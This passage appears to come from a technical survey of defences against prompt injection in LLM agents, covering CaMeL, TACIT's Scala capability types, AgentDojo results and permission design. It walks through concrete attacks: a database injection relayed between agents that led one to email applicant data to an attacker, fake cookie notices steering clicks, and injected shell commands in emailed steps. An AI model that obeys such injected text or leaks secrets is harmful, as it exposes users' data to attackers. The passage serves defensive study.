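AgentDojo's scores should be treated with some caution. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some injections overwrite information the task depends on. In one example, the injection replaces the contents of a bill the agent has to pay, so the agent can't complete the task under any defence. The attacks are also fixed in advance. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 without any defence, so CaMeL had nothing left to prevent. The researchers warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is safe, because attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model tested in a large exercise.

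### Where CaMeL's protection ends

CaMeL can fail when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A second agent read the applicants' database, which contained an injection, and a third sent messages. All three used CaMeL. The coordinator's written instructions to the third agent included the summary, with the injection still in it. The third agent's planning model treated the whole text as a trusted request and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

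Data lost its link to its source when it became part of a sentence. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and changing the interpreter so that tool results can never enter the instruction channel. Across their tests on AgentDojo tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. They used no data policies in these tests, so the results measure only how well CaMeL protects the plan.

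Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to plan for. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote a program with branches for everything it expected to see. These programs contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five for AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could also steer an agent into the wrong branch. For instance, the approved plan might include a click to close a cookie notice, and a fake notice inside an advertisement could make the agent use that click on a link to the attacker's website.

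*INFUSE* (2026) reports a test of a CaMeL-style control on shell agents with five models, which found no clear drop in successful attacks. This result applies only to that adaptation of CaMeL. Still, one permitted shell command can do many different things, so a plan made of shell commands probably restricts an agent much less than a plan made of narrow tool calls.

### Capability types in Scala

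Martin Odersky, who designed the programming language Scala, and colleagues built a system called TACIT. It uses an experimental Scala feature that records in a function's type which capabilities the function can use, so a function that sends text over the network has a different type from one that only calculates. The agent submits Scala programs, and TACIT runs them only if the compiler accepts them.

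Suppose the developer has marked the file with the database password as classified. When the agent's program reads it, the password arrives inside a wrapper:

```scala
val password = readClassified("secret/db.txt")
password.map(p => p.length)    // accepted
password.map(p => upload(p))   // rejected
```

The `map` method applies a function to the wrapped value, but accepts only functions that hold no capabilities. The compiler accepts the second line because counting letters needs no capabilities, but rejects the third before the program starts because `upload` needs network access. The result of the second line stays wrapped. If the program prints it, the developer sees the number, but the agent's model receives only asterisks. When a task requires a model to read classified text, TACIT can use a separate, trusted model.

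An ordinary sandbox would miss this leak if it allowed the agent both to read the project and to contact its model provider. Each step is permitted, and the harm comes from sending the provider what the agent read. But somebody has to mark secret files, such as the password file, in advance, or the compiler will treat them as ordinary text.

Types also help to withdraw access. A program requests a directory for a block of code, and the compiler rejects code that tries to keep the file capability after the block ends. This gives some of the benefit of Redell's forwarding object, but only when the program's structure can express the time limit.

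Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a sample project with secret files. They paired 12 tasks with ten injections and added 11 requests in which the user directly tried to obtain secrets. With the wrapper, neither of the two models leaked anything in 131 trials. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets twice and MiniMax M2.5 11 times. Only three of those 13 leaks came from injections, so the test provides more evidence about malicious users than about malicious web pages.

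They also compared TACIT's results on AgentDojo with CaMeL's published results. The figures below show the percentage of tasks completed with OpenAI's o4-mini-high model.

| Part of AgentDojo | CaMeL | TACIT |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Office work | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Odersky and colleagues call the two systems' results comparable, but the gap seems too large for that on office work and Slack. The results with Gemini 2.5 Pro were closer, except on travel, where CaMeL scored 1.4%, probably because something went wrong in that test. One attack on TACIT counted as a success because the agent, although it booked the right hotel, quoted reviews that contained the attacker's recommendation of another. The rules allowed the agent to show public reviews to the user, so this was hardly a security failure.

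*Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) extends Scala's system so that code can exclude whole kinds of capability without naming each one. The paper includes safety proofs verified by the proof checker Lean. Like the proof for EROS, these proofs cover a formal model, so an error in the Scala compiler could still let an unsafe program through.

### Does newly written code remove the old barrier?

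EROS had few applications, Capsicum often required developers to divide their programs, and WASI still needs people to port libraries. Agents might avoid this problem because much of their code is new. Varda and colleagues note that people have strong preferences about programming languages, but a model will write in whatever language it is asked to use. A company can therefore design a narrow interface first and have the model write code that uses it.

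Odersky and colleagues' experiments support this for short programs. They tested three models on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. In all six comparisons, the models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote Scala for TACIT than when they called tools in the usual way. For every model and task type, at most 8% of the programs needed another attempt after a compiler error, even though they used an experimental Scala feature that models have rarely seen in training. The shared library took about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each new set of tools needed a few hundred more.

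Besides short programs written by the model, coding agents need existing compilers, test suites, package managers and version control. On 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved only five fewer with TACIT than with ordinary tools, but the model could still run external commands. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that TACIT's guarantee doesn't extend to those commands, and they recommend adding an ordinary sandbox. If the developer permits a build tool, for example, it can run whatever the project's build script contains.

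The other designs have similar gaps. MicroPython includes only a small part of Python's standard library. Monperrus's agent has trouble with Rust packages that need build scripts. Developers must rewrite existing MCP tools for Wassette, which Microsoft calls the biggest barrier to adoption. Cloudflare sells containers as well as isolates, and in September it announced that it had rebuilt the containers for agents and made them start six times faster (Cloudflare, 2026). This suggests that newly written JavaScript is not enough for agents.

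AI may lower this part of the barrier too. Microsoft was looking into AI tools for porting, and a coding agent built most of Willison's sandbox. But someone has to maintain a ported tool as the original changes, and Caja's history suggests this can be harder than writing it.

Even with suitable tools, somebody has to decide which permissions to grant. A developer who wants a bug fixed can't easily say which files the agent will need, so the natural choice is to grant access to the whole project. Odersky and colleagues argue that frequent requests for approval tire users, who then stop reading them. Microsoft's instructions for Wassette say that users may sometimes have to tell the agent to "please fix the permission errors", which doesn't encourage careful review.

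Having the model write the policy is a poor substitute, at least with small models. Progent works this way, and in Xu and colleagues' tests its policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. The policies also blocked between 25% and 77% of the changes the agents tried to make under attack, so many of them were both too strict and too loose. CapLite avoids this by taking permissions from the user's request, but it has to ask for confirmation when the request describes a recipient without naming one.

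An agent can still do harm with a narrow and correct grant. CapLite controls who receives a message but not what the message contains, and CaMeL can't guarantee that a summary is accurate. If the developer asks the agent to email the installation steps to a colleague, the agent needs a capability to send that email. An injection could then add a harmful command to the steps, and the colleague might run it.
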